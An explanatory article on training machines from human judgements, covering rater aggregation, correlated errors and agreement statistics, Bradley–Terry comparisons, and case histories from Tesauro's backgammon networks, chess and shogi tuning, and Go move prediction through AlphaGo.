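# Human judgements from many raters as a training signal for machines, from board-game experts to task platforms

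## Kinds of judgement and why averaging them can help

Training on human judgement is a form of machine learning in which people judge a set of examples and a program learns to predict how they would judge new ones. Researchers use it when nobody can write down a rule for what they want. The rules of chess determine whether a program has won, but no formula separates a good summary from a bad one, so people have to judge. The practice dates back at least to the backgammon programs of the late 1980s. It later spread to Go programs that imitated strong players, image collections that online workers sorted for a few cents a picture, and chatbots that companies tune towards the answers people prefer. By 2026, paid experts and other AI systems were doing much of the judging.

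A rater here is anyone who gives such a judgement, paid or not. Raters make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to ask several of them about the same item and combine their answers, a step called aggregation. Aggregation works very well when raters make different mistakes and hardly at all when they make the same ones.

A model here is a formula with many adjustable numbers. To train one, a programmer gives it an item, compares its output with the rater's judgement, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the model gives usable judgements on items that no rater has seen.

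Many of the early cases come from board games such as Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more empty territory than the other. A position is the arrangement of stones at one moment, with around 250 possible next moves, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Judging who is ahead is hard because counting stones barely helps. A big group is worthless if the opponent later captures it whole, as *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains. Professionals can often see who is ahead, but even they cannot put into words what separates a good position from a bad one, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017).

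### Four forms of judgement

A score is a number on an absolute scale. For example, a hotel guest might rate a stay 8 out of 10, or a Go player might judge that Black is 12 points ahead. Training moves the model's output closer to the rater's score. Each score carries a lot of information, but scores from different raters are comparable only if the raters use the scale in the same way, and one guest may give an 8 where another, equally satisfied, gives a 6.

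Opticians avoid that problem by asking whether this lens or the last one was clearer. This is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two items is better. The board-game equivalent is to show a player two positions and ask which one they would rather play as White. Raters don't have to agree on what an 8 means, but a single comparison doesn't show how much better one item is.

Some judgements are choices among many options, as when a Go player picks one move out of 250. The model assigns a probability to every option, and training raises the probability of the chosen one at the expense of the others. Each Go move can be treated as 249 comparisons between the chosen move and the alternatives, but most of these are weak evidence of what the player thought, because players seriously consider only a handful of moves.

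A label puts an item into a category. For example, an email user marks a message as spam, or a Go player marks a group of stones as alive or dead. *Unraveling Go gaming nature by Ising Hamiltonian and common fate graphs* (2018) calls stones alive if the opponent cannot capture them and dead if they cannot escape capture. Training on labels works much like training on choices, except that the categories are the same for every item, whereas the moves a player can choose from differ between Go positions.

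### Turning comparisons into numbers

Comparisons need one more step before they can stand in for scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out in the 1920s. It gives every item i a single strength, s_i, and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

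Two items of equal strength are equally likely to win. With a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the stronger item wins with probability 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every strength changes no prediction, because only the gaps matter. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve, with a gap of 1 equal to about 174 rating points.

In practice, people usually use the formula in reverse. They collect the results of many comparisons and find the strengths that make those results most probable. In one example, four teams play 22 games among themselves. Teams B and D play only against A and C, with D winning seven of its nine games and B winning eight of its thirteen. Although they never meet, D's fitted strength is 0.78 higher than B's, which gives D a 69% chance of beating B. In the same way, a few thousand comparisons can rank items that no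 rater saw side by side. Reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during its training, rely heavily on this.

The model assumes that one number per item is enough. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths will fit those preferences. The model also gives the same 73% whether one rater wavers or a population splits 73 to 27.

### Why a majority can beat its members

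In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical argument for asking several people, now known as Condorcet's jury theorem. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of them correct. Suppose each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently, so that one person's mistake carries no information about anyone else's. Then the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

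If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that all five are right (17%), exactly four are right (36%), and exactly three are right (31%). The majority is right 92% of the time with eleven such raters and 98% with twenty-five.

Larger panels are more accurate when raters judge independently and each is right with probability 0.7. Adding two raters to an odd-sized panel can change the majority verdict only when the panel is one vote apart. The other votes then cancel, leaving a single rater to decide. The new raters correct a wrong verdict if the deciding rater is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.147. They are less likely to overturn a correct verdict, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.063.

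On a question that most people get wrong, asking one person is better than taking a majority vote. If each rater is independently right only 40% of the time, adding two raters to the first has a 0.096 chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 0.144 chance of overturning a right one. Each further pair also lowers the majority's accuracy, which is 32% with five raters and 15% with twenty-five.

Raters who are worse than a coin toss overall should be rare, but a respectable average can hide questions that most raters get wrong. If raters are right 90% of the time on two thirds of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is 70%. Five of them voting get about 72% of the items right, compared with 84% if they were right 70% of the time on every item. A crowd of thousands gets nearly all of the easy items and almost none of the deceptive ones, for a total of about 67%, which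 is worse than one rater working alone.

In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) took the answers that 138 British teenagers had given to a standard intelligence test of 60 puzzles, each with eight possible answers. They drew random crowds of different sizes, chose each crowd's most common answer to every puzzle, and marked the result as though one person had sat the test. The crowd's IQ rose quickly to about 115 at 14 members, one standard deviation above the average teenager, and then levelled off. With eight options, the right answer could win with less than half the votes if it got more than any single wrong one, but on some puzzles it apparently did not. When the crowds came only from teenagers with IQs of 80 to 90, very large crowds did worse than smaller ones. Bachrach and colleagues suspect that popular wrong answers outvoted the correct ones on the hard puzzles.

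### When errors move together

The theory does not assume that any of those teenagers copied from a neighbour, and putting them in separate rooms would have made little difference. Votes can be secret and still depend on one another because they have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several such causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. If a witness lies convincingly, twelve jurors who never speak to each other will tend to make the same mistake.

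For averaged scores the damage is easy to calculate. Split each rater's error on an item into a part that all the raters have in common and a part that is theirs alone. Averaging n raters leaves the common part untouched and divides the variance (the average squared size) of the private part by n. Write ρ for the correlation between two raters' errors: 0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. In this set-up ρ is just the common part's share of one rater's total error variance, and a little algebra shows that n correlated raters are worth

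n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. That is the effective number of raters. For 100 raters whose errors correlate at 0.1, the sum is 100/10.9, or about nine. Hiring 900 more raises it only to 9.9, because the formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 5 raters | 25 raters | 100 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
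| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the limits on information from dependent sources to be "remarkably low". Correlated mistakes limit majority votes in a similar way. If 100 raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes correlate at 0.1, the approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a majority that is right about 91% of the time, and adding more raters would not raise that above 92%. If the mistakes were independent, the majority of the 100 would almost always be right.

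Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labelled. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Nine AI models from seven families were equivalent to about two. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, reports a similar result for AI judges, with 21 of them equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The human figure probably overstates how independent the labels were. Kohli took the majority of the 100 people as the correct answer, so any mistake that most of them made was counted as correct.

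A shared error is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, so adding raters does not remove it. Suppose Go players tend to overrate a certain kind of loose formation by ten points. Asking a thousand of them gives a very precise estimate that is ten points too high. A model trained on those estimates will learn to overrate the formation too, since nothing in the data marks the extra ten points as a mistake. Individual raters' slips push the model in different directions on different positions, so they mostly cancel over a large training set, even if each position had only one rater.

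A correlation can also miss a shared error completely. If every rater scores every item five points too high and otherwise errs at random, their errors do not rise and fall together, so ρ is zero, but the average is still five points too high.

### Agreement is not accuracy

In most projects nobody knows the right answers, so nobody can measure errors directly. What people measure instead is inter-rater agreement, how often raters give the same judgement of the same item. The raw percentage is hard to interpret because raters agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

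κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything lower. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests and agree on 70. One of them uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 of the items, or 54%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. The correction is largest when one category dominates. If 95% of utterances are statements and both people label at random in that proportion, they will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

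Kappa is a poor stand-in for accuracy because it can be low when raters are accurate and high when they are inaccurate. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time on a two-way question agree on 82% of items, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If the two categories are equally common, their kappa is 0.64. If one category makes up 95% of the items, the same raters get a kappa of about 0.25, and a project manager might well discard their work.

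The opposite failure, in which raters agree on wrong answers, is more dangerous for training because it looks like success. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give the extreme case of two raters who always choose the wrong one of two labels and so agree 100% of the time. They also describe a real project to mark names in text, where raters tended to overlook the same difficult names, which raised their agreement on wrong answers. Even unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's AI models gave the same answer, it differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time. If the models had erred independently, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

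## Expert ratings of backgammon positions, 1987 to 1992

Backgammon provided an early test of training programs on scores versus pairwise comparisons. In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher and strong backgammon player, trained programs first on scores he gave to moves and then on the moves he chose when playing. He was almost the only rater, so other people's judgements could do little to offset his mistakes.

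In backgammon, two players race their checkers in opposite directions along a track, moving them according to the roll of two dice. Landing on a lone opposing checker hits it and sends it back to the start. Placing two or more checkers on the same spot, called making a point, keeps them safe and blocks the opponent. Each turn has 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, or about 400 possibilities. Programs of the time could not look far ahead, so they had to evaluate positions by their features, as people mostly do.

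### Scoring the moves

*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1987) described a neural network, a model that combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. The network took in the board before and after a move and scored the move. A separate program listed the legal moves, and the network played the one it scored highest.

The training set in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1989) had 3,202 positions, in which Tesauro scored moves from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. About 1,250 positions were from textbooks, and their scores tended to follow the opinions of the books' authors. Another 1,000 came from games Tesauro had played against himself, and most of the rest were positions that earlier networks had misplayed.

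Tesauro scored only the few moves in each position that he thought relevant. Training on those moves alone would have left out many kinds of bad move, so the training program also used some of the unscored ones. It skipped an unscored move at least three quarters of the time and otherwise gave it a random score between −65 and +35. The average was −15 because an unscored move was assumed to be probably bad. The best network won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, compared with 45% for a network trained without the random scores.

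The network's inputs also relied on Tesauro's knowledge of the game. In an early version, the same input switched on when a move made a new point and when it added checkers to an existing one. Because making a certain point is so valuable, the network learned to keep piling checkers onto it. Tesauro and Sejnowski fixed this by giving the two events separate inputs. They also gave the network precalculated values, such as the chance of a checker being hit. Without these, it won only 41% of its games against Gammontool.

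Tesauro then played the network himself and lost, 11 games to 9. He attributed the loss to luck. In nine of the games, the network made at least one mistake as serious as carelessly losing a piece in chess, but it won five of those through lucky dice rolls. He and Sejnowski estimated that it would beat an expert 35–40% of the time in the long run.

Some of the network's blunders came from scoring each move on its own. In one position, the right play was to hit an enemy checker. The network scored that move 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but gave 0.98 to a quieter move that would have been correct if no hit had been available. Adding a very low score for the quiet move to the training set didn't help, because similar moves had high scores in so many other positions. Tesauro and Sejnowski report that they had to add about 20 handmade positions of the same type to correct the error.

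### Learning from choices instead

Tesauro's 1988 paper *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* proposed dropping the scores. An expert would need far too long to score every legal move, including the hopeless ones, but a network that never sees bad moves will rate everything highly. Tesauro thought a bigger problem was that experts in many fields don't think in absolute scores, which makes it extremely difficult to build a training set from such scores. It is more natural to let the expert play and record the moves he chose and the alternatives.

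Each recorded choice then became a set of pairwise comparisons. If Tesauro picked one of 20 legal moves, the position it led to counted as better than each of the 19 positions he passed up, so he didn't have to label the bad moves separately. He trained the network on each pair in both orders, which made 38 examples from that one choice, compared with three or four scored moves per position under the old method. The extra examples made training slower.

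A network that takes in two positions and picks the better one can give inconsistent answers. Its choice might change when the positions are swapped, or it might rank a above b, b above c and c above a. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two mirrored halves with the same weights. Each half reduces one position to a single number, V, and the output depends only on the difference between the two numbers. Swapping the positions therefore turns an output of 0.8 into exactly 0.2, and the rankings cannot be circular. With the usual S-shaped output curve, this is the Bradley–Terry model, except that the network calculates each item's strength from its features. This lets it rate positions that appeared in no comparison, as reward models with the same structure later did for chatbot answers. The network learns V from comparisons, so Tesauro did not need anyone to score positions.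 After training, the program needs only one half of the network to choose a move. It calculates V for the position each legal move leads to and plays the move with the highest value.

For the experiment, he recorded 400 games in which he played both sides. He left out positions where the two sides had already passed each other, sorted the rest into five categories and trained a separate network on each. He set aside 200 positions per category to test how often the network chose the same move he had. "Bearing in" in the table means bringing checkers into the final quarter of the track, and "bearing off" means removing them from the board.

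| Test | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: bearing off | 82% | 83% |
| Agreement: bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Agreement: opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Agreement: opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| Agreement: all other positions | 58% | 65% |
| Games won against Gammontool | 59% | 64% |
| Games won against Tesauro | 35% (estimate) | 42% |

The "all other positions" category was the largest and hardest, and it mattered most for winning games. The new network, with about 300 weights, did better in this category than the old one, which had 8,000. It also made fewer and less serious blunders, and Tesauro could usually see why it had made them.

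The gains are less certain than they look in the table. With 200 test positions, going from 58% to 65% means matching 14 more of Tesauro's moves, and some of that could be luck. The result against Gammontool is more reliable because the old system played 500 games and the new one played 2,000. But the new networks also had simpler inputs and no random scores, and Tesauro thought that removing the random scores might explain part of the drop in blunders. The 400 games recorded only his preferred moves, so the score-trained networks in the agreement test apparently had no graded ratings to learn from. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons make better use of recorded choices, but it doesn't show that they beat a full set of careful scores, which nobody had collected.

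Tesauro was the expert who rated the positions, the author and one of the network's opponents. A network that copied one of his bad habits would agree with him more often and so do better on the test. The program Gammontool was the only independent check, and it wasn't a demanding one. Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would beat it 60% of the time and an expert 75%.

Tesauro then used comparison training in Neurogammon, a complete backgammon program. It won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London and became the first learning program to win a tournament (Tesauro, 1989, *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*).

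### From backgammon to chess and shogi

Others had already tuned programs to prefer experts' moves over the alternatives. Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1967 and to work on chess by Thomas Nitsche in 1982 and Tony Marsland in 1985. In 1988 the team behind Deep Thought, the chess machine that preceded Deep Blue, tried a similar method on 868 grandmaster games, adjusting about 100 weights on the assumption that each winner's moves were better than the other legal moves.

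The Deep Thought team found that the program did not always play better when it agreed with grandmasters more often. Nowatzyk (2000), in *DT eval tune*, recalls that the best settings usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of tuning, although agreement kept rising until round 20 or 30. This may be partly because the tuning looked only three moves ahead, compared with nine or more in real games. Some weights also applied to situations that rarely came up in the 868 games used for tuning, so the program could easily learn the wrong values for them.

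Comparison training had a small part in Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's developers set most of its weights by hand. Using comparison training, they found that the weights for the pawns that shelter the king were too low, and they raised them before the match. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, point out that Tesauro, in his account, did not explain the procedure or say whether the program set any weights automatically.

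The method had far more influence on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Kunihito Hoki's program Bonanza won the world computer championship in 2006. According to *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006), Hoki had tuned more than 10,000 weights on about 60,000 games between experts. A later version had more than 40 million weights.

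Hoki and Kaneko describe how that later version learned. For each move in an expert game, the program searches briefly from the position it leads to and from the position after every alternative, giving each a value s. Each alternative then adds a penalty:

penalty = 1 / (1 + exp(0.0273 × (s_played − s_alternative)))

An alternative adds 0.06 to the total if the program scores it 100 points (slightly less than a pawn) below the expert's move, and 0.94 if the program scores it 100 points above. The total is roughly the number of moves the program wrongly ranks above the expert's, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. If two experts chose different moves in the same position, the opposing adjustments cancel out, so individual players' idiosyncratic choices do less damage than they would with a single expert.

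The final version picked the expert's move in 37% of the positions held back for testing. Good players often disagree about a move, so a program can play well with a match rate this low, and Bonanza won the world championship again in 2013. By then, no program with a hand-tuned scoring function had finished in the top five for five years. *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar result, with trained weights winning 87% against the same program's hand-tuned weights.

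The players' skill still mattered. Hoki and Kaneko retrained Bonanza on amateurs' fast games and matched it against the version trained mostly on professionals' games. The retrained version won 33% of the time when it used games from the weakest group of amateurs, and 42% when it used games from the strongest. The real gap is probably wider, because all the amateur versions started from weights already tuned on the professional games.

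### What TD-Gammon learned without an expert

Tesauro's next backgammon program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself instead of from the expert's choices. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of who would win towards the estimate it made one move later, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. It also adjusted its estimates from earlier in the game, by smaller amounts. The first games were random and often lasted hundreds of moves or more, so Tesauro didn't expect much.

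In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), Tesauro compared networks trained on expert choices with networks trained by self-play, giving both the same plain description of the board. The best expert-trained network, which learned from over 15,000 positions, won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool. The best self-play network won 66.2%, and it beat the expert-trained one in 55% of 10,000 games. It also matched Neurogammon, which had the advantage of hand-built inputs. When Tesauro gave the self-play networks those inputs too, they beat Neurogammon nearly 60% of the time.

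The self-play networks' advantage may come partly from the volume of training. The best one with the plain inputs trained on 200,000 games, or at least ten million positions, more than any expert could have worked through. Tesauro suggested that playing style also mattered. The expert-trained networks copied a human style built on blocking, which often led to complicated positions they couldn't handle. The self-play networks raced and attacked more, and they had practised the positions that resulted.

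In 1989 Tesauro and Sejnowski wrote that a network taught only by an expert could not surpass that expert, except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance. The expert-trained networks never became as good as their expert. The comparison-trained system of 1988 still lost 58% of its games to Tesauro, so it was limited by how imperfectly it copied his judgement rather than by the judgement itself. TD-Gammon was not limited by an expert's skill, and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

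TD-Gammon also exposed an error shared by the best players. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had opened with a risky play called slotting when they rolled 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. Comparison training on their games would have taught a program to slot, no matter how many games it used. TD-Gammon instead split the two checkers furthest from home. When both positions were played out to the end many times with different dice, splitting came out ahead. TD-Gammon chose the moves in those trials, so they weren't fully independent evidence. But a few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from competition.

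TD-Gammon's own estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, in a game where a normal win is worth one point and the candidate moves often differ in value by much less than a tenth. It still chose well because the positions it compared were similar, so its estimates for them were too high or too low by about the same amount and the errors cancelled out.

Tesauro thought the dice had helped by forcing the program into a wide variety of positions. In games without dice, a program that plays only itself can settle into a poor strategy that works against its own narrow style, as researchers had already seen in checkers and Go. Go programs kept learning from human moves for another two decades, until AlphaGo Zero learned without them in 2017.

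## Learning Go from the moves of many players, 1991 to 2017

Like Tesauro, Go programmers could use either scores or recorded moves, and nearly all chose recorded moves. No project appears to have collected numerical ratings of positions from many Go experts and trained a program on them. Millions of game records exist because people play for enjoyment and online servers save the games. Each recorded move counts as a comparison with every other legal move.

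### The missing ratings

The closest thing to a large set of expert ratings is probably the Go Teaching Ladder, which Jean-loup Gailly and Bill Hosken started in 1994. Until 2016, players could submit a game, and a stronger volunteer would comment on it move by move. The volunteers ranged from amateurs to professionals. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) collected about 10,000 of these games to study what Go programs had already learned, not to train them to play. The comments would be hard to convert into scores because they are in words. Reviewers also often mentioned things that didn't happen in the game and left out common things that any player would notice.

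Researchers who want numerical evaluations of such positions now get them from a program. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) used about 69,000 positions from the same archive, but took the win rates and score estimates from KataGo, an open-source Go program much stronger than any human. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) used KataGo to analyse over 10 million positions from human games.

Other early work on judging Go positions did not supply expert scores for training. The *Computer Go Test Collection* is a set of positions for testing programs, and *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions Via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001) trained its evaluator with the method behind TD-Gammon, which needs no such scores.

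### Ranking 12 million patterns

Work on learning from game records dates back at least to 1991, when Enderton and Stoutamire each used them to find which local patterns strong players favour. Early data sets were small, and as late as 2002 one group trained a neural network on 25,000 moves.

Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006), in *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, used 181,000 games between professionals, or about 45 million moves. A pattern in their system is an exact arrangement of stones around the empty point where a player is about to move. They recorded the pattern around each move at 14 sizes, from the point's immediate surroundings to the whole board, and kept the 12 million that professionals had played at least twice. In a new position, the program finds the largest known pattern around each legal move and ranks the moves by the values of their patterns.

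Training estimates each pattern's underlying value from the professionals' choices. In the model, this value varies somewhat from one position to another, and the expert plays whichever move has the highest value at the time. If a professional plays pattern A when B and C are also available, training raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimates for B and C. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, but with random variation that follows a bell curve.

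On 4,400 new games, the program ranked the professional's move first 34% of the time and in its top five 66% of the time. It did best in the first 30 moves, when it could often match the whole board to a standard opening.

A simpler method did almost as well. It divided the number of times professionals played a pattern by the number of times they could have played it, ignoring what else was available. Stern and colleagues think this works because many patterns belong to standard corner sequences. The next move in such a sequence is usually the best on the board when it is available, so professionals play it often whatever the alternatives. The full ranking model still gave better probabilities. Assuming about 250 moves a game, its typical probability for the professional's actual move works out at roughly 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 29 for the simpler method.

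Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan. People who played against the pattern program estimated its rank at 10 to 15 kyu, the level of a modest club player. It was strong in the opening and weak in fights that required looking ahead. It also seemed to play better against better opponents, which Stern and colleagues attributed to its use of expert patterns.

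### Moves as teams of features

An exact pattern is no help in a position that doesn't contain it. Coulom, in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), described each move by several general features and learned a strength for each one. He wrote the Bradley–Terry model with γ in place of exp(s), so that the chance of i beating j is γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). This extends easily to a contest with n entrants:

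P(i wins) = γ_i / (γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_n)

A Go position with 250 legal moves is treated as a contest among those moves, won by the one the player chose. Each move is a team of features, and its strength is the product of the features' strengths. A feature with a strength of 2 doubles the strength of any move that has it, and a feature with a strength below 1 lowers it.

Coulom used ten kinds of feature. Eight are tactical, such as whether the move captures something and how far it is from the previous move. The ninth comes from 63 random games that the program plays from the current position, counting how often the player ends up owning the point. The tenth is the local arrangement of stones, with 16,780 possible shapes. His example is a move with these five features:

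| Feature of the move | Strength |
|---|---|
| Extends a group that the opponent has just threatened to capture | 11.37 |
| Lies on the second line from the edge | 1.49 |
| Is diagonally next to the opponent's last move | 2.84 |
| Is directly next to the player's own last move | 3.08 |
| Lies on a point that either side could end up owning | 1.41 |

Multiplying these gives a strength of about 209. The program also needs the strengths of the other moves to get a probability. If there were 249 other moves, each with a strength of 1, the chance of a strong player choosing this one would be 209/458, or 46%.

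The strengths also show how much players respond to each other. A move directly next to the opponent's last one has a strength of 4.32, while a move on the far side of the board has a strength of 0.21. Placing stones where the opponent can capture them at once has a strength of only 0.06.

Coulom found the strengths by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying this rule to each feature i:

γ_i ← W_i / Σ_j (C_ij / E_j)

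W_i is the number of times players chose a move with the feature. The sum is over all recorded positions. E_j is the total strength of all legal moves in position j, and C_ij is the strength of the feature's teammates in that position, added up over every legal move that has the feature.

Suppose a feature appears on one of the 250 legal moves in each of 1,000 positions, and players chose that move 40 times. If every strength starts at 1, each position adds 1/250 to the sum, for a total of 4. The new strength is 40/4, or 10, because players chose the move ten times as often as expected by chance. Now suppose that after the first round the feature's teammates have a combined strength of 2 and the strengths of the legal moves in each position still add up to 250. The sum becomes 8 and the feature's strength drops to 5, since its teammates explain part of its success. Stronger rivals make E_j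 larger and the sum smaller, so each win adds more to the feature's strength.

Each update replaces the function Coulom wanted to maximise with a simpler one that equals it at the current guess and is never above it elsewhere. Moving to the maximum of the simpler function therefore cannot make the fit worse. Coulom also gave every feature one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent of strength 1. Without them, a rare feature that nobody chose would get a strength of zero, and so would every move that had it.

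The program trained for about an hour on 652 games that strong players had played in January 2006 on KGS, a public Go server. On games from the following month, its top choice matched the player's move 34.9% of the time. It typically gave the player's move a probability of 1 in 14.7, compared with 1 in 243 for a random guess.

The result is close to the 34% that Stern and colleagues got with almost 300 times as many games, but the two test sets were different. The earlier program predicted openings much better, because its training games included so many that it had memorized them, while Coulom's predicted the middle of the game much better. Coulom's program also used the previous two moves, which helps a lot with prediction.

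Coulom doubted some of the model's assumptions. Multiplying strengths implies that a feature is worth the same whatever it is combined with, which he thought was probably wrong. The model also treats each position as separate evidence, although consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical. He suggested using only one or two positions from each game. The similarity between positions later caused problems for AlphaGo's developers too.

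### Weak alone, useful in a search

A program that always plays the move with the highest probability is "terribly weak", according to Coulom. It makes some good-looking moves and then blunders badly, because it doesn't understand the position. Prediction rates don't show this problem because they count every move that differs from the expert's as one miss, whether it is an ordinary move or one that loses a large group and can lose the game.

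The same patterns were useful in Coulom's program Crazy Stone, which used Monte Carlo tree search. This method plays many simulated games from the current position to the end, partly at random, and gives more simulations to the moves that have won more often. It needs no human judgement of who is ahead, because each simulated game ends with a winner under the rules.

Crazy Stone used a small, fast set of pattern features to choose more sensible moves in its simulated games, and the full set to narrow its search. The search looked first at the top-ranked move and added others gradually. By Coulom's formula, the second move is added after 40 simulations, the tenth after about 2,000 and the twentieth after about 60,000. The program can therefore still consider a good move with a low rank, but only after many simulations.

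Coulom tested each use against GNU Go, a program that relied on older search methods. The table shows how often Crazy Stone won in 170 games on a small board and 192 on a full one.

| Use of the patterns | 9×9 board | 19×19 board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 0% |
| Better moves in the simulated games | 68.2% | 0% |
| Better simulated moves and a narrower search | 90.6% | 37.5% |
| The same, with four times as long to think | not tested | 57.1% |

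On the full board, Crazy Stone did not win a single game when it used the patterns from players' moves only to make its simulated games more realistic. It improved when it also used the patterns to choose which moves to examine. It then used the simulated games to judge whether those moves worked.

### Networks that play well without searching

By 2013 the best published prediction rate was about 41%. The next gains came from deep convolutional networks, which learn their own features by applying the same small filters at every point on the board through many layers. The final step still uses Coulom's formula, but without the teams. The network gives each of the 361 points a number s, converts it to exp(s), and divides by the sum of these values over all points.

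In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) predicted expert moves with 41.1% accuracy on one collection of games and 44.4% on another. They left previous moves out of the network's input, even though including them would probably have raised its accuracy, because the network could have learned to play near the last move instead of learning to judge the position. That shortcut works when an expert made the last move, but in a real game a weak opponent or the network itself might have made it.

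Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the previous moves and used a larger network. They collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games, trained the network on 27.4 million of them and tested it on the rest, where it predicted 55% of the moves. They also measured how well networks of different sizes played when they simply chose their most probable move:

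| Player | Moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters per layer | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters per layer | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters per layer | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters per layer | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| Human, 6 dan | 52% | 100% |

Predictors that guessed 30% to 40% of moves correctly had been poor players, but above that range, each extra percentage point of accuracy made a predictor much stronger. The human in the table is Aja Huang, one of the paper's authors. He guessed 52% of moves correctly, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so the network was roughly as good as he was at guessing other players' moves.

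GNU Go was no longer a hard test, but the network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulated games per move. Its worst mistakes were in judging whether large groups were alive or dead, which a search handles well. The player's actual move was among the network's ten most probable choices 94% of the time, so a search limited to those ten would rarely leave it out. Adding such a search to the network produced a program that beat the network alone in 87% of games.

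Weaker players had contributed more of the KGS games than stronger ones. Maddison and colleagues therefore gave the network each player's rank as an input during training and set that input to the top rank when it played. Researchers later developed this approach much further in chess and Go models.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a move predictor and a position evaluator with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the predictor on 28.4 million positions from KGS games by players of 6 to 9 dan. On another million positions, the predictor correctly predicted the player's move 57.0% of the time.

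In matches, AlphaGo used a version that scored 55.4% and took 5 milliseconds per position. The version that scored 57.0% averaged its predictions over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board and took about 55 milliseconds. When both chose moves without searching, the more accurate version won 69% of the games. Inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%, because its slowness left the program able to examine far fewer positions.

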